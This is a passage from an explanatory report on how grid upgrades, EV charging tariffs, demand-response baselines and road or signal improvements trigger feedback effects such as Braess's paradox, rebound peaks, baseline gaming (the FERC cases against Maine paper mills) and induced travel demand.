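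The researchers then simulated the German transmission grid under the country's official expansion plans, using the windiest hour of an autumn, and found the paradox twice. First, the grid company Amprion strengthened lines around Gütersloh, which drew more power through the whole corridor between Landesbergen and the Ruhr, including parts owned by another company, TenneT, which had no plans to strengthen them. Second, a new direct-current link from Emden to the Ruhr drew so much power toward Emden that it overloaded an older line nearby. The plan also included an upgrade of the older line, which would prevent the overload if it were finished before the new link. The researchers warn that if the upgrade came late, the new link could be useless or even dangerous.

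They also doubled the capacity of each line in turn. Most upgrades hardly affected the other lines, and the larger effects were about evenly split between higher and lower loads. A line with spare capacity can carry a higher load, so an upgrade that raises loads doesn't necessarily threaten a blackout. *Adding only the right lines in energy networks*, the team's account for general readers, acknowledges that most grids have enough spare capacity to withstand the paradox and that operators check many scenarios. But operators sometimes have to act quickly, and Schäfer and colleagues note that joining two sections of the Landesbergen substation played a crucial part in the European power outage of November 2006.

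### What a better physical model can foresee

An engineer who knows the lines, the generation and the demand can calculate the effect of a new line before anyone builds it. Customers behave the same before and after the line is added, so assuming fixed demand adds no error, and any error in the predicted reward comes from the model of the network. On roads, by contrast, even a perfect model of the lanes and signals would not reveal Braess's paradox unless it also included drivers who switch to faster routes.

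The distinction is less sharp when generation and demand depend on the network. Schäfer and colleagues had to take both from a model of the European electricity market, because power companies choose which plants to run partly based on price. The circulating flow, however, can occur without these decisions.

The harm may also be distributed differently. In Braess's road network, every driver's trip gets longer, while the upgrade in the ring reduces the load on two lines and increases it on another that was not strengthened. Schäfer and colleagues use the term "Braess's paradox" more loosely, counting a higher load on part of the network. The loss of synchrony in Witthaut and Timme's model is closer to the original paradox because it affects everyone on the grid.

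Operators can also use the paradox in reverse, by switching off selected transmission lines to improve the performance of the rest. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes how a controller could do this, although most networks normally run with every line in service. The controller can test each change in a physical model beforehand, whereas setting prices requires knowing what customers will do.

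### Cheap hours and rebound peaks

Electricity companies often charge less at night, when demand is low. Electric cars suit these tariffs because a car plugged in at six in the evening can usually wait until midnight to charge. But if many owners program their cars to start charging when the cheap period begins, they create a new peak, known as a rebound or shadow peak. This usually strains the local transformer first, which may serve fewer than a dozen homes.

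Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this with 202 electric cars in Alberta in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*. They randomly assigned 70 cars to a time-of-use group, whose owners earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Another 70 went to a managed group, whose owners earned the same reward at any hour but let an app schedule their charging. The other 62 formed a control group. Few of the cars shared a transformer, so the researchers sorted them into sets of ten and calculated how far each set would have exceeded the capacity of a typical transformer.

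The time-of-use group cut its charging in the expensive hours by 48 percent, and the overload in those hours fell by 70 percent, but the overload in the cheap hours rose by 133 percent. Each period covers half the day, so the two changes nearly cancel, and the total overload rose by only about 10 percent. The new peak was a more serious problem, because it raised average maximum demand on a ten-car transformer to 24 percent above the control group's. A company rewarded only for reducing evening demand would have judged the tariff a success, even though its transformers wore out faster.

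Observations from existing grids fit this result. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (Brylle, Andersen and Madsen, 2026) examines a Danish substation serving an area with many electric cars. There, 76 percent of overloads occurred between midnight and 6 a.m., when power was cheapest, and load reached 50 percent above the transformer's rating. *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* (Rowland) describes groups of British homes that all have electric cars. Their overnight peak is about four times the early evening one, and demand jumps at 00:30. Neither study is a controlled experiment, and people also charge overnight because it is convenient.

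A Dutch randomized trial compared an evening fee with an all-day fee. Dijkstra, Kopányi and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatieve nettarieven kunnen piekvraag sturen en netcongestie verminderen*, studied 611 households with electric cars over five winter months. Two groups paid 25 euro cents for each kWh they drew above 5 kilowatts (kW). A car charger alone can draw 11 kW.

- **Charge from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m.** Average use in those hours fell by 0.29 kW, from a previous 1.28, but use jumped after 2 a.m. The households' own peaks did not fall.
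- **Charge at all hours.** Use above the limit fell by about 17 kWh a month, from a previous average of 105, and the households' own peaks fell too. Some owners simply charged their cars more slowly.

The effect disappeared in both groups soon after the trial ended, so the households had been responding to the price rather than forming a lasting habit.

Lower household peaks do not guarantee a lower neighborhood peak, since neighbors may peak at different times. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, a review by Hirth (2026), reports a further analysis of the trial, with the households grouped in tens. The all-hours charge had no effect on the groups' combined peaks. The evening charge made overloads worse overall, because it caused more overload after 2 a.m. than it prevented before then.

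### When the price responds too

Hirth mainly argues that researchers have exaggerated rebound peaks. He found 38 simulation studies of cars that charge when power is cheap, and 34 of them fixed the prices in advance. In those 34, the simulated cars all charge in the cheapest hour, and the price stays low however many do. In a real wholesale market, millions of cars charging at once would raise the price in that hour and make other hours more attractive.

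Hirth simulated a German neighborhood of 100 homes, half of which had a car that charged, and sometimes sold power back, according to the hourly wholesale price. When charging did not affect prices, the neighborhood's peak demand rose by 260 percent. When prices responded to the charging of 9.5 million such cars nationwide, the peak rose by 5 percent. Both figures are adjusted for the extra electricity that the cars use over the year. Without that adjustment, the second would be about 25 percent.

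The price protects a neighborhood only if the rest of the country behaves in much the same way. When Hirth kept these cars in half the local homes but cut the national fleet to a quarter of its size, the neighborhood's peak rose by 78 percent. A wealthy suburb that buys electric cars early could be in this position. The simulation also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate their customers' charging, but Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they do not yet.

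This feedback also doesn't help much when a tariff's cheap hours are fixed months ahead. If every car in the Alberta time-of-use group had started charging at 10 p.m., the reward would still have been 3.5 cents. Five of the six field studies in Hirth's review found a new peak, and four of those five involved tariffs with preset hours. Hirth's result is therefore good evidence against the most alarming forecasts for hourly pricing, but it doesn't overturn the field evidence that preset cheap periods can create new peaks.

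### Ways to spread the charging

The simplest remedy is to avoid a common starting time. Hirth reviews a simulation from South Australia in which every home had an electric car. A cheap period starting at 1 a.m. overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with 5 under a flat price, and staggered starting times prevented the overloads. In an American simulation, cars that started charging as soon as the cheap period began raised the peak of a residential network by 20 percent, while random starting times lowered it by 5 percent. Staggering adds some complexity, and customers may complain if a neighbor's cheap hours begin earlier.

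A company can also tie the price to the load on the local transformer. Brylle and colleagues favor such tariffs and estimate that they could save 13 to 48 million Danish kroner per overloaded substation by delaying or avoiding new equipment. A field experiment at public charging stations in Utrecht, the one exception among Hirth's six field studies, combined hourly prices with a network charge of this kind. Congestion fell by 21 percent, from 1.6 to 1.3 percent of the time. The operator also capped charging in the low-price tiers to prevent a delayed peak. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, doubt that prices specific to each place and moment are politically feasible for homes.

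Managed charging solves the coordination problem directly, because software can let the cars on one transformer take turns. In Alberta it cut overloads in the expensive hours by 66 percent without increasing them at night, and maximum demand was 17 percent below the control group's. Owners overrode the schedule in fewer than 1 percent of sessions. However, 20 of the 70 managed cars left the experiment, 9 of them because of password problems with Tesla's system, compared with 9 departures in the time-of-use group.

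Bailey and colleagues had recruited volunteers from a region with about 600,000 electricity customers. Burlig and colleagues started from nearly all the single-family households with electric cars that a California supplier could identify, and offered managed charging to a random selection of them. Enrollment was 1.0 percent without a payment and 4.6 percent with a payment of $40 a month, about 15 percent of a typical bill. Even the households that enrolled for $40 rarely let the app manage their charging. Across all the households offered managed charging, the researchers found no meaningful change in when people used electricity, and they judge that the payments needed to attract customers probably exceed the benefits.

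These results are compatible. The app works for people who use it, but a supplier that predicts its effect from volunteers will greatly overestimate it. *AI in Charge* reports that a large AI-managed charging tariff cut household demand in peak hours by 42 percent. A cut that large does not rule out a new peak at night, since the Alberta time-of-use group cut its charging in the expensive hours by slightly more.

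### Paying people to use less than usual

Some electricity companies pay customers to cut their use when power is scarce. A meter can record what a customer used but not what the customer would have used without the payment. The company has to estimate that amount, called the baseline, usually from recent use. Customers can then earn more by raising their use while the company is setting the baseline.

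Suppose a refrigerated warehouse normally draws 100 kW in the afternoon and can draw at most 130 kW. Electricity costs it 20 cents per kWh. Its electricity company sets a baseline from the warehouse's average use over five four-hour afternoons. The company then announces 20 afternoons on which it will pay 50 cents for every kWh the warehouse uses below the baseline, which stays fixed throughout.

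| | Honest reduction | Inflated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Use while the company sets the baseline | 100 kW | 130 kW |
| Use on the 20 paid afternoons | 80 kW | 100 kW |
| Recorded reduction | 1,600 kWh | 2,400 kWh |
| Actual change in use | 1,600 kWh less | 600 kWh more |
| Payment received | $800 | $1,200 |
| Cost of the extra electricity | $0 | $120 |

The second warehouse earns more but saves no electricity. A controller rewarded for recorded reductions would rate it the better customer and, if it could choose whom to pay, would favor customers like it. Inflating the baseline costs $120 and would bring in only $60 if the warehouse were paid for a single afternoon. It is profitable because the company keeps using the same inflated baseline.

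Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, did something very similar, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). Lincoln had joined a program in which the New England grid operator paid for reductions in grid use on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. The operator calculated the first baseline from five business days in July 2007. Each day, Lincoln turned down its own generator and drew about 19 MW from the grid during program hours, instead of its usual 16. The extra power cost about $10,000.

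The operator normally updated the baseline daily, but it left out any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to reduce use. This exclusion is sensible, because without it a customer who really cut its use every day would soon have a lower baseline and receive nothing. Lincoln offered reductions almost every weekday at the lowest permitted price, and the operator nearly always accepted. The baseline therefore fell only slowly, from 19.4 MW to 17.7 MW over six months, and stayed above the mill's usual 16 MW while the mill ran as normal. On the first day alone, the operator paid $5,015 for a reduction that FERC found had not happened.

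FERC brought a similar case against Rumford Paper, another Maine mill. Its investigators concluded that Rumford had also cut its own generation and bought replacement power during the baseline period (Troutman Energy Report, *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation*, 2013). In the settlement FERC approved in March 2013, Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the allegations. FERC also penalized Competitive Energy Services, the consultancy that had helped Rumford take part in the program, and its managing member, Richard Silkman (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program*, 2013).

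| | Payments to return | Penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Paper | $379,016 | $5 million | FERC order, August 2013 |
| Rumford Paper | $2,836,419 | $10 million | Settlement, March 2013 |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7.5 million | FERC order, August 2013 |
| Richard Silkman | None listed | $1.25 million | FERC order, August 2013 |

Lincoln settled as well. FERC approved the agreement in June 2016, nearly nine years after the five days in July. Lincoln accepted a $5 million penalty and again neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

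### Strategic classification

Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters gave a general account of such behavior in a 2016 paper on what they called *strategic classification*. A designer announces a rule that treats people according to some measured feature. People can then change the feature, at a cost, to get a better result. Someone whose feature is x will change it to x′ if

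benefit at x′ − benefit at x > cost of moving from x to x′.

Lincoln spent about $10,000 to change a measurement, its use of grid power on five days. The benefit was $379,016, as long as nobody noticed. The grid operator wanted Lincoln to reduce its use, but the size of that reduction didn't change. Drivers who send false reports to route planners also change a measurement without changing what it is meant to represent.

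In the basic model of the 2016 paper, changing the feature never changes the thing of interest, but in practice it may. The honest warehouse lowers its recorded use by actually using less, which is what the company wants to pay for. The Dutch households that charged their cars more slowly are an intermediate case, because they lowered their own peaks but not the combined peaks of groups of ten, which matter more to the local grid.

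One remedy is for the electricity company in the example to pay only for reductions beyond the first 30 kW. Inflating the baseline would then earn the second warehouse nothing, since it can't draw more than 130 kW. But the honest warehouse, which cut its use by 20 kW, would also get nothing.

The company could instead set a new baseline before each paid afternoon. The second warehouse would then have to spend $120 every time to gain $60. In early 2008, the New England operator proposed a change in this direction, which was to raise the minimum price at which customers could offer reductions. It would then accept offers less often and update baselines more regularly, but it would also turn away genuine reductions whenever the market price was below the new minimum.

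A company can also measure a program's overall effect without individual baselines. *Residential customer response to real-time pricing* (Wolak, 2006) reports a randomized trial of higher prices at critical times in Anaheim, California. The control group shows how much electricity the other households would have used on average without the higher prices. A company can use this comparison to judge whether its program works, but not to decide how much to pay a particular household.

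Dijkstra and colleagues avoided that problem in the Dutch trial. They gave each household a monthly budget, subtracted charges for use above 5 kW and let the household keep what was left. The budget was 50 euros for the all-hours group and 35 for the evening group, based on each group's average use before the trial. A household that had raised its use beforehand would hardly have changed the average of a group of about 180. A group average works for households with similar cars and chargers, but a grid operator would struggle to form a group that large from paper mills like Lincoln's.

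## How faster roads attract more travel

Most of the electricity customers in these studies moved their use from one hour to another. Drivers also change when they travel, but a faster road attracts trips that people would otherwise have made by train, to somewhere closer, or not at all. This effect is called induced demand. Unlike Braess's paradox, it doesn't require a particular network shape, so it can reduce the benefit of almost any change that speeds up a busy road.

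### One road

A model with a single road shows how this works. If Q thousand people an hour use the road, each trip takes

10 + 20Q/R minutes.

The 10 is the travel time on an empty road, and the rest is delay. R stands for capacity, but it sets how quickly delay builds up rather than a maximum level of traffic. Doubling R halves the delay at a given level of traffic. R starts at 4.

People differ in how long a trip they will put up with. If they line up from the most willing to the least, the Q-th thousand will bear a trip of up to 60 − 5Q minutes. The first thousand would sit in traffic for nearly an hour, while the eighth would stay at home rather than spend much more than 20 minutes. Traffic settles where the trip takes exactly as long as the last person to join will bear:

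10 + 5Q = 60 − 5Q.

This gives Q = 5, so 5,000 people an hour travel and each trip takes 35 minutes. If only 4,000 traveled, the trip would take 30 minutes, and people willing to spend up to 40 minutes would join them.

A controller now retimes the signals and raises R from 4 to 5. A designer who assumes fixed demand keeps Q at 5 and predicts trips of 30 minutes. But at 30 minutes the road attracts more people, and traffic settles where 10 + 4Q = 60 − 5Q. About 5,560 people an hour then travel, and the trip takes 32.2 minutes.

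The outcome depends on how many more people would travel if the trip were slightly faster. Suppose instead that the Q-th thousand people will accept a trip of up to 37 − 0.4Q minutes. Under the old signals, 5,000 people travel and the trip takes 35 minutes, so a traffic count made before the change would be the same for both populations. Under the new signals, though, about 6,140 people travel and the trip takes 34.5 minutes.

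| | Old signals | New signals, fixed demand | New signals, limit of 60 − 5Q | New signals, limit of 37 − 0.4Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,556 | 6,136 |
| Minutes per trip | 35 | 30 | 32.2 | 34.5 |
| Total travel time (hours, for each hour of traffic) | 2,917 | 2,500 | 2,984 | 3,533 |
| Gain to travelers (hours, for each hour of traffic) | – | 417 | 244 | 42 |

The last row gives the change in traveler surplus, which is the value of trips to the people who make them minus the burden of travel on those people. Everyone who traveled before gains the minutes saved. New travelers gain half as much on average, because their gains range from nearly the full saving, for those who had almost decided to travel anyway, to almost nothing, for those who were barely persuaded. Travelers gain overall with either population, but by less than the designer promised. Total travel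 time rises in both cases because the extra trips take more time than the faster signals save.

A short formula gives the share of the promised saving that survives. Let a be the number of minutes that another thousand trips adds to everyone's trip, and b the number of minutes by which the trip must shorten to attract another thousand. If a saving of s minutes remains in the end, s/b thousand newcomers have arrived and have added a × s/b minutes of delay. The designer promised 5 minutes, so

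s = 5 − a × s/b, which gives s = 5 × b/(a + b).

Here a is 4. About 56 percent of the saving remains when b is 5, and about 9 percent remains when b is 0.4. The saving shrinks toward zero as b does, but on a single road it never becomes negative, because the extra travelers come only if the trip is shorter than it was. A loss like the one in Braess's network requires drivers who delay each other on several roads.

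Planners have a version of this model for whole networks. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* notes that a fixed table of trips becomes hard to believe over 20 or 30 years, or when a project is large enough to change where and how often people travel. The textbook's alternative lets the number of trips between each pair of places depend on travel time. The textbook says this alternative predicts a project's effects more accurately than the basic model but is harder to fit to data. Many agencies still don't use it. Volker, Kim and Hosseinzade write in *Exploring the Integration of Induced Travel into Cal-B/C* that most conventional tools for comparing costs and benefits don't fully account for induced travel.

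### Roads and traffic in 228 metropolitan areas

Since both populations fit the same traffic counts, an analyst can learn b only from places where capacity has changed. The best-known attempt is Duranton and Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011). They start from the same idea as the one-road example, that people keep adding trips until the last one is only just worth taking, and they explicitly set Braess networks aside as pathological cases. They aim to measure an elasticity, the percentage by which driving rises when a city has one percent more lane-kilometers of interstate highway.

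In the one-road example, capacity rises by 25 percent and trips rise by 11 or 23 percent, so the elasticity is roughly 0.4 or 0.9. At an elasticity of 1, traffic would grow by the same percentage as capacity, and the trip would take 35 minutes again.

The data cover the 228 US metropolitan areas that had interstates in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those 20 years, interstate traffic in the average area more than doubled, while lane-kilometers grew by only about 12 percent. Even if new lanes attract traffic in proportion to their length, they explain only a small part of the growth in traffic. Population, incomes and other factors also changed, so an analyst has to separate their effects from the effect of roads.

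A harder problem is that governments do not place roads at random. Sometimes they build where they expect traffic to grow, so the traffic causes the road, and a simple comparison overstates the effect of roads on driving. Sometimes they build to prop up declining cities, and the comparison understates it. *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments*, in Access Magazine, reports an earlier analysis of California which found that every 10 percent of extra traffic went with 3 percent more road capacity.

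Duranton and Turner therefore looked for *instruments*, which are facts that influenced how many roads a city has today but have no other connection with how much its people drive. They used three:

- the kilometers of interstate that a national plan of 1947 drew through the area;
- the kilometers of railroad there in 1898;
- the routes of major exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850.

Explorers' routes, old railroads and the 1947 highway plan each predict today's interstates. Many highways follow the paths that explorers found, and builders turned many abandoned railroads into roads. An explorer crossing the Badlands, or a railroad company hoping for a quick profit in a farming economy, probably could not have anticipated commuting in the 1990s. The planners of 1947 wanted to connect the main population centers and serve national defense. The mileage they gave each city closely matches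 its population in 1950 but is unrelated to how fast it was growing. Because bigger cities got more planned highway and also have more traffic, the method works only if the analysis accounts for population, which Duranton and Turner did.

Their preferred estimate is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11, which means that 10 percent more interstate leads to about 10 percent more driving on interstates. Simpler methods gave similar estimates of 0.86 from comparing cities with one another and 1.00 from comparing changes within cities over ten years. The preferred estimate, which uses instruments, is higher than the one from comparing cities, which suggests that, if anything, governments built more interstate in places with less demand for travel.

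When the three instruments are used one at a time, the 1947 plan gives an estimate of 1.10, the railroads 1.03 and the explorers 0.75, although the last is imprecise enough to be compatible with 1. Separate estimates for each year fall from 1.18 in 1983 to 0.93 in 2003, a decline too small to distinguish from chance.

If new road space fills with traffic, so should the space that drivers free up by switching to buses. Duranton and Turner also tested this prediction of their result, and found no evidence that cities with more buses had less interstate traffic, other things being equal.

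Traffic signals are mostly on ordinary city streets, so the most relevant figure for someone who controls them is the elasticity for major urban roads other than interstates, which was between 0.67 and 0.89. This range is less certain because the historical instruments do not predict the amount of such roads well. It therefore comes only from comparing cities and may partly reflect roads that governments built in response to traffic.

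### Who does the extra driving

Duranton and Turner then tried to account for the 10.3 percent of extra interstate traffic that follows a 10 percent increase in interstates.

| Source | Share of the extra traffic | Main step in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 19–29% | Truck traffic rises by about 15 to 23 percent, and trucks make up 13 percent of interstate traffic |
| Households already there | 9–39% | They drive 1.1 percent more, either spread over all roads or entirely on interstates |
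| People moving in | 5–21% | Population rises by about 2 percent over 20 years |
| Traffic from other roads | 0–10% | Major urban roads lose at most about half a percent of their traffic |

The ranges are wide, and the shares add up to the whole increase only if each is at its upper limit. At the lower limits, they leave two-thirds of the extra traffic unexplained. The accounting is good evidence that several groups respond, but it can't establish which responds most. The upper limit for households is four times the lower limit, because the travel surveys recorded how far people drove but not on which roads.

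Duranton and Turner found surprisingly little diversion from other roads, given that rerouting alone nearly eliminated the saving in inner Cottbus, but the two findings concern different scales. Duranton and Turner looked for traffic moving between whole classes of road across a metropolitan area, whereas the simulated commuters in Cottbus switched from particular bypasses to particular streets. A controller in charge of one corridor should therefore expect much more diversion than Duranton and Turner found, but probably fewer trucks, since truck traffic in cities responded less to major roads than long-distance trucking did to interstates.

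The economist Anthony Downs described the effect on a single road in 1962. When a road speeds up at rush hour, drivers converge on it from other routes, other times of day and other modes of transport. Manville (2024) points out in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* that rush hour can become as slow as before without anyone making a new trip, if enough people who had been avoiding it come back. People who now leave when they want to still benefit, even though rush hour is no faster.

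### Does one number fit every road?

According to a 2025 review by researchers at the University of California, Davis, a 10 percent increase in road capacity increases driving by 3 to 8 percent in the short run and by 8 to 10 percent or more in the long run, over three to ten years. Traffic per lane therefore falls by about 2 to 6 percent at first, but eventually is at most 2 percent below its original level.

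Most recent work finds a long-run elasticity near 1. Manville describes studies of 93 Japanese urban areas, of American states and of 545 European cities that all found this. The study of the states used as its instrument the number of years a state's representatives had served on congressional transportation committees, because seniority brings in highway money but is unrelated to how much people want to drive. Another study matched similar cities among 101 American urban areas instead of using an instrument, and it also found an average elasticity of 1.

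Chang and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed Duranton and Turner's data to see whether the response differs between cities. They estimated elasticities from 1.45 in cities with little traffic to about 0.8 in the most congested. At 0.8, adding 10 percent to capacity would lower traffic per lane by only about 2 percent. The estimates are imprecise, and Manville notes that the figure for congested cities is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

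Earlier studies found smaller responses, and skeptics still cite two of them. Robert Cervero followed 24 freeway projects in California over 15 years and concluded in 2002 that the elasticity was about 0.4 once he allowed for growth that would have happened anyway. He argued that a corridor is a better unit of study than a county, because people decide whether to use a particular road. Manville objects that 19 of the 24 projects lay in only four counties and were segments of larger widenings, so there were fewer independent cases than it seems. Manville adds that Cervero measured each freeway's share of its county's driving, not the amount, and so could not detect extra traffic on other roads.

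The other study, by Patricia Mokhtarian and colleagues, compared 18 widened stretches of Californian highway with similar stretches that were not widened. Traffic grew equally on both over 20 years. But Mokhtarian's team took the 18 stretches from an older project whose researchers had deliberately chosen widenings that were unlikely to make traffic faster. If a wider road saves no time, the one-road example also predicts no extra travel. The result is therefore little evidence about roads that do get faster, though it illustrates that people respond to the time they save rather than to the width of the road.

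Before writing, Manville chaired a panel of eight experts whom a Southern California planning agency had asked about toll lanes. The practitioners on the panel tended to doubt that an elasticity of 1 suited any individual project, while the academics were more comfortable with it. Manville sides with the academics, because an average is the best forecast for a particular road unless someone can give a specific reason why that road is different. He found most of the proposed reasons unconvincing. The one he takes seriously is that widening an existing road opens up less new land than building a new one, so it may attract less traffic. The Japanese study found some sign of this, but nobody has tested the idea properly in the United States.

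Manville expects a newly built toll lane to add about as much driving to a region as a free one, even though the toll should keep out the low-value trips that a free road attracts. Most of the drivers who pay will come from the free lanes alongside. When they switch, the free lanes speed up and new trips fill the space they left.

Manville says that no study has tested this argument. The nearest evidence points somewhat the other way, since cities with more tolled roads had less induced driving in the European study. However, the European tolls mostly covered every lane of a highway, which leaves no free lanes to fill up, and in 77 of the 545 cities the whole highway network was tolled. The argument and the European result are compatible if the effect of tolls depends on whether free road space remains nearby. The argument also wouldn't apply if an agency tolled an existing free lane, because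 that adds no space.

Planners' models often predict far smaller effects. Manville gives a calculation for 20 new lane-miles near Riverside, California, in which an elasticity of 1 implies about 100 million extra vehicle-miles a year. A travel model for neighboring Orange County predicted 7.4 million from 16 lane-miles of toll lanes. The places and the lanes differ, but those differences alone can't explain a tenfold gap per lane-mile. Part of the gap arises because such models partly assume fixed demand. They usually let faster roads change people's routes and modes, but often not the number or length of their trips.

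California's environmental reviews now treat the extra driving a road project causes as a harm in itself. They use an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways, but the state is re-examining these figures. Caltrans' *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026) describes a project to study whether the lower figure suits California, how to leave out trucks, and what happens at bridges and tunnels, where a few extra lane-miles may remove a bottleneck that holds up a much longer stretch of road. The state transportation department scheduled the project to finish at the end of November 2026.

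In *Investigating the Ability to Assess VMT Impacts of Rural Capacity-Enhancing Projects*, Dion, Patire and colleagues (2026) used county data from 1990 to 2024 and found no consistently strong or stable link between highway capacity and driving in rural counties. Changes in population and employment mattered more. That fits the theory, because a wider road saves little time where there was little congestion. But they also found the records of rural roads and traffic too poor for reliable estimates, so they recommend caution about applying urban elasticities to rural areas and don't offer a rural elasticity.

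Another Californian project, UC ITS's *Re-Examining Induced Travel in California and its Attendant Policies*, sets out the conjecture that most induced travel comes from the jobs and new residents that a road attracts, and little from long-time residents who drive more. Road improvements that leave the local economy unchanged would then speed up traffic permanently. The project was due to run until August 2026, and its description includes no findings. Duranton and Turner's estimates don't rule the conjecture out. Newcomers account for at most about a fifth of the extra driving, but trucks, which also follow economic activity, account for up to 29 percent. If the conjecture is right, retimed signals in an established neighborhood should attract less traffic than a new highway to the edge of town.

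### Better control instead of more lanes

Nearly all this evidence concerns road construction. A controller works with existing roads, and it usually changes travel times by much less than a new lane would. FHWA examined whether measures such as signal timing, ramp metering and faster clearance of accidents also attract traffic. It reasoned that drivers don't care whether a shorter trip is due to a wider road or a better program, so there is no reason in advance to expect them to behave differently.

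Estimates like Duranton and Turner's are still a poor guide to how much driving will increase when signals are retimed. They relate driving to lane-kilometers over a whole area, and retiming signals adds no lane-kilometers. It also speeds up traffic only at busy times and on part of each trip. If retiming cuts travel time on a main road by ten percent, and a commuter spends half her travel time on that road, her whole trip takes only five percent less time.

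For a signal corridor, FHWA borrowed estimates of how travelers respond to changes in travel time from a model of Portland, Oregon. Those estimates cover new trips and changes of route and hour, but not people who move house or buy a car. Retiming the signals attracted about 3 percent more traffic, which made travel times 1.2 percent longer than they would have been with the new signals and no added traffic. Even with 10 percent more traffic, the corridor did better than it had under the old signals. Similarly, at the simulated intersection in Kuwait, the learned controller kept most of its advantage when traffic rose by 15 percent.

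Smoother traffic can still save drivers time even when induced demand cancels the reduction in pollution. In the early 2000s, Robert Noland and colleagues simulated smoother traffic, including better-coordinated signals. With the number of cars held constant, emissions fell because cars stopped and accelerated less often. The researchers then added vehicles to represent induced demand, and the reduction disappeared once they had added enough. Each additional car burns fuel for its whole trip, which is more than an existing car saves by spending less time stopping and starting at lights.

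#### Atlanta

FHWA also had good traffic records from Atlanta, which would be more convincing than a simulation. The archive it used began in 2001 and contained speeds and volumes from freeway sensors spaced every third to half of a mile. In 2008 the state installed ramp meters on many of these freeways, began paying towing companies to clear truck accidents quickly, and posted travel times on electronic signs. FHWA compared ten stretches, each in its busy direction, with freeways that had no meters until 2010 or later.

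It found no discernible increase in traffic attributable to the measures. Traffic on the ten stretches rose and fell with traffic in the rest of the region. On one stretch of the I-285 ring road, FHWA noted a small improvement in the morning and a small rise in traffic during the first year, but the rise didn't stand out later.

Drivers had little to respond to, though. Between early 2008 and early 2010, congestion fell on only three of the ten stretches, by 5 percent at most. On the stretch with the largest improvement, peak traffic also fell by 3.8 percent, so lighter traffic, rather than the meters, may have made trips faster. FHWA suggests that many of the freeways were already too congested for the meters to help. The recession also made the meters' effect harder to isolate. Driving in the region fell by 4.7 percent between 2006 and 2008, then rose by 3.4 percent by 2010.

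In the one-road example, raising R from 4 to only 4.1 shortens the trip by 19 seconds and increases traffic by 1.2 percent. That extra traffic cancels half of the promised 37-second saving, yet FHWA could not have detected it, because the economy alone moves traffic by 3 to 5 percent. Atlanta is therefore good evidence that modest improvements don't cause a large increase in traffic, but very weak evidence that they cause no increase at all.

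#### The San Francisco Bay Area

FHWA also ran the Bay Area's regional planning model, which links daily travel decisions to a simulation of where households and businesses locate. In the model, operational measures increased driving in proportion to the time they saved. FHWA reported the results mainly as greenhouse gas emissions, which fall when traffic flows smoothly and rise with the distance people drive. Changes in regional emissions ranged from −1.5 to +1.0 percent. Bundles of measures that substantially cut congestion still reduced emissions slightly, while weaker measures, such as ramp metering alone, slightly increased them.

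FHWA then fed the extra demand into a detailed simulation of Interstate 15 in San Diego. The measures had cut emissions in that corridor by 2 to 9 percent with fixed demand, and they cut emissions by 1 to 9 percent with the extra demand included. The second range is probably too favorable, because the simulation couldn't accommodate all the additional driving the regional model predicted. FHWA believes the benefit would have been close to zero or slightly positive if it had.

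The results from Atlanta and the Bay Area seem to conflict but can both be true. If extra driving is proportional to time saved, meters that save almost no time will attract almost no traffic. The Bay Area model also includes slow changes, such as families moving farther out, which two or three years of records from Atlanta could hardly show. The model's designers assumed that people respond to travel time, so its output shows how large the response would be if they are right but is not independent proof that people respond.

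FHWA's research on the Bay Area found that development followed reliable roads, where travel time varies little from day to day, as well as fast ones. A controller that prevents occasional severe delays without shortening the average trip may therefore attract traffic too. A designer who checks only average travel time for signs of induced demand would not expect this extra traffic.

FHWA recommends evaluating such projects for at least one year, and perhaps two, so that changes in demand have time to appear. Two years is a sensible minimum, but if the Davis review is right that the full response takes three to ten years, a two-year study will still miss much of it. Recessions and changes in fuel prices are more likely to distort longer studies, which is why comparison roads are important. Atlanta's comparison roads were imperfect because they received some of the same measures, including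 the travel-time signs.

Even good data on a road corridor cannot show whether driving increased across the region. *Estimating Induced Travel from Capacity Expansions on Congested Corridors* (2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, examined four lane expansions in California. According to Manville, speed and traffic both rose on the widened roads, but the study could not determine whether the added traffic was new driving or had moved from other roads.

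### Easier trips at the same speed

Travel can also increase when trips become less of a burden but no faster. Self-driving cars may do this by letting people read or sleep on the way, or by running errands with nobody inside. In 2018, Mustapha Harb, Joan Walker and colleagues reported an experiment that imitated such a car by giving 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week. The chauffeur would drive the family's car with or without the family in it. The distance the households' cars traveled rose by 83 percent. In a later experiment with 43 households around Sacramento, it rose by 60 percent, and more than half of the increase came from trips without any household member in the car.

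These are large effects, but a few dozen households given a free service for a week or two may behave differently from millions who own self-driving cars. Some of the households probably saved up errands for the chauffeur. The researchers also changed how only a few families felt about driving, so traffic stayed the same. If everyone had such a car, traffic would slow down and discourage some of the new trips.

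In the one-road example, suppose more comfortable cars make everyone willing to bear 10 more minutes, so the limit becomes 70 − 5Q, while R stays at 4. From an experiment on a few people, with trips still taking 35 minutes, we would predict that traffic will grow from 5,000 to 7,000 an hour. But when everyone has the new car, traffic settles at 6,000 an hour, and the trip takes 40 minutes.

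## Ramp metering and the waiting it moves

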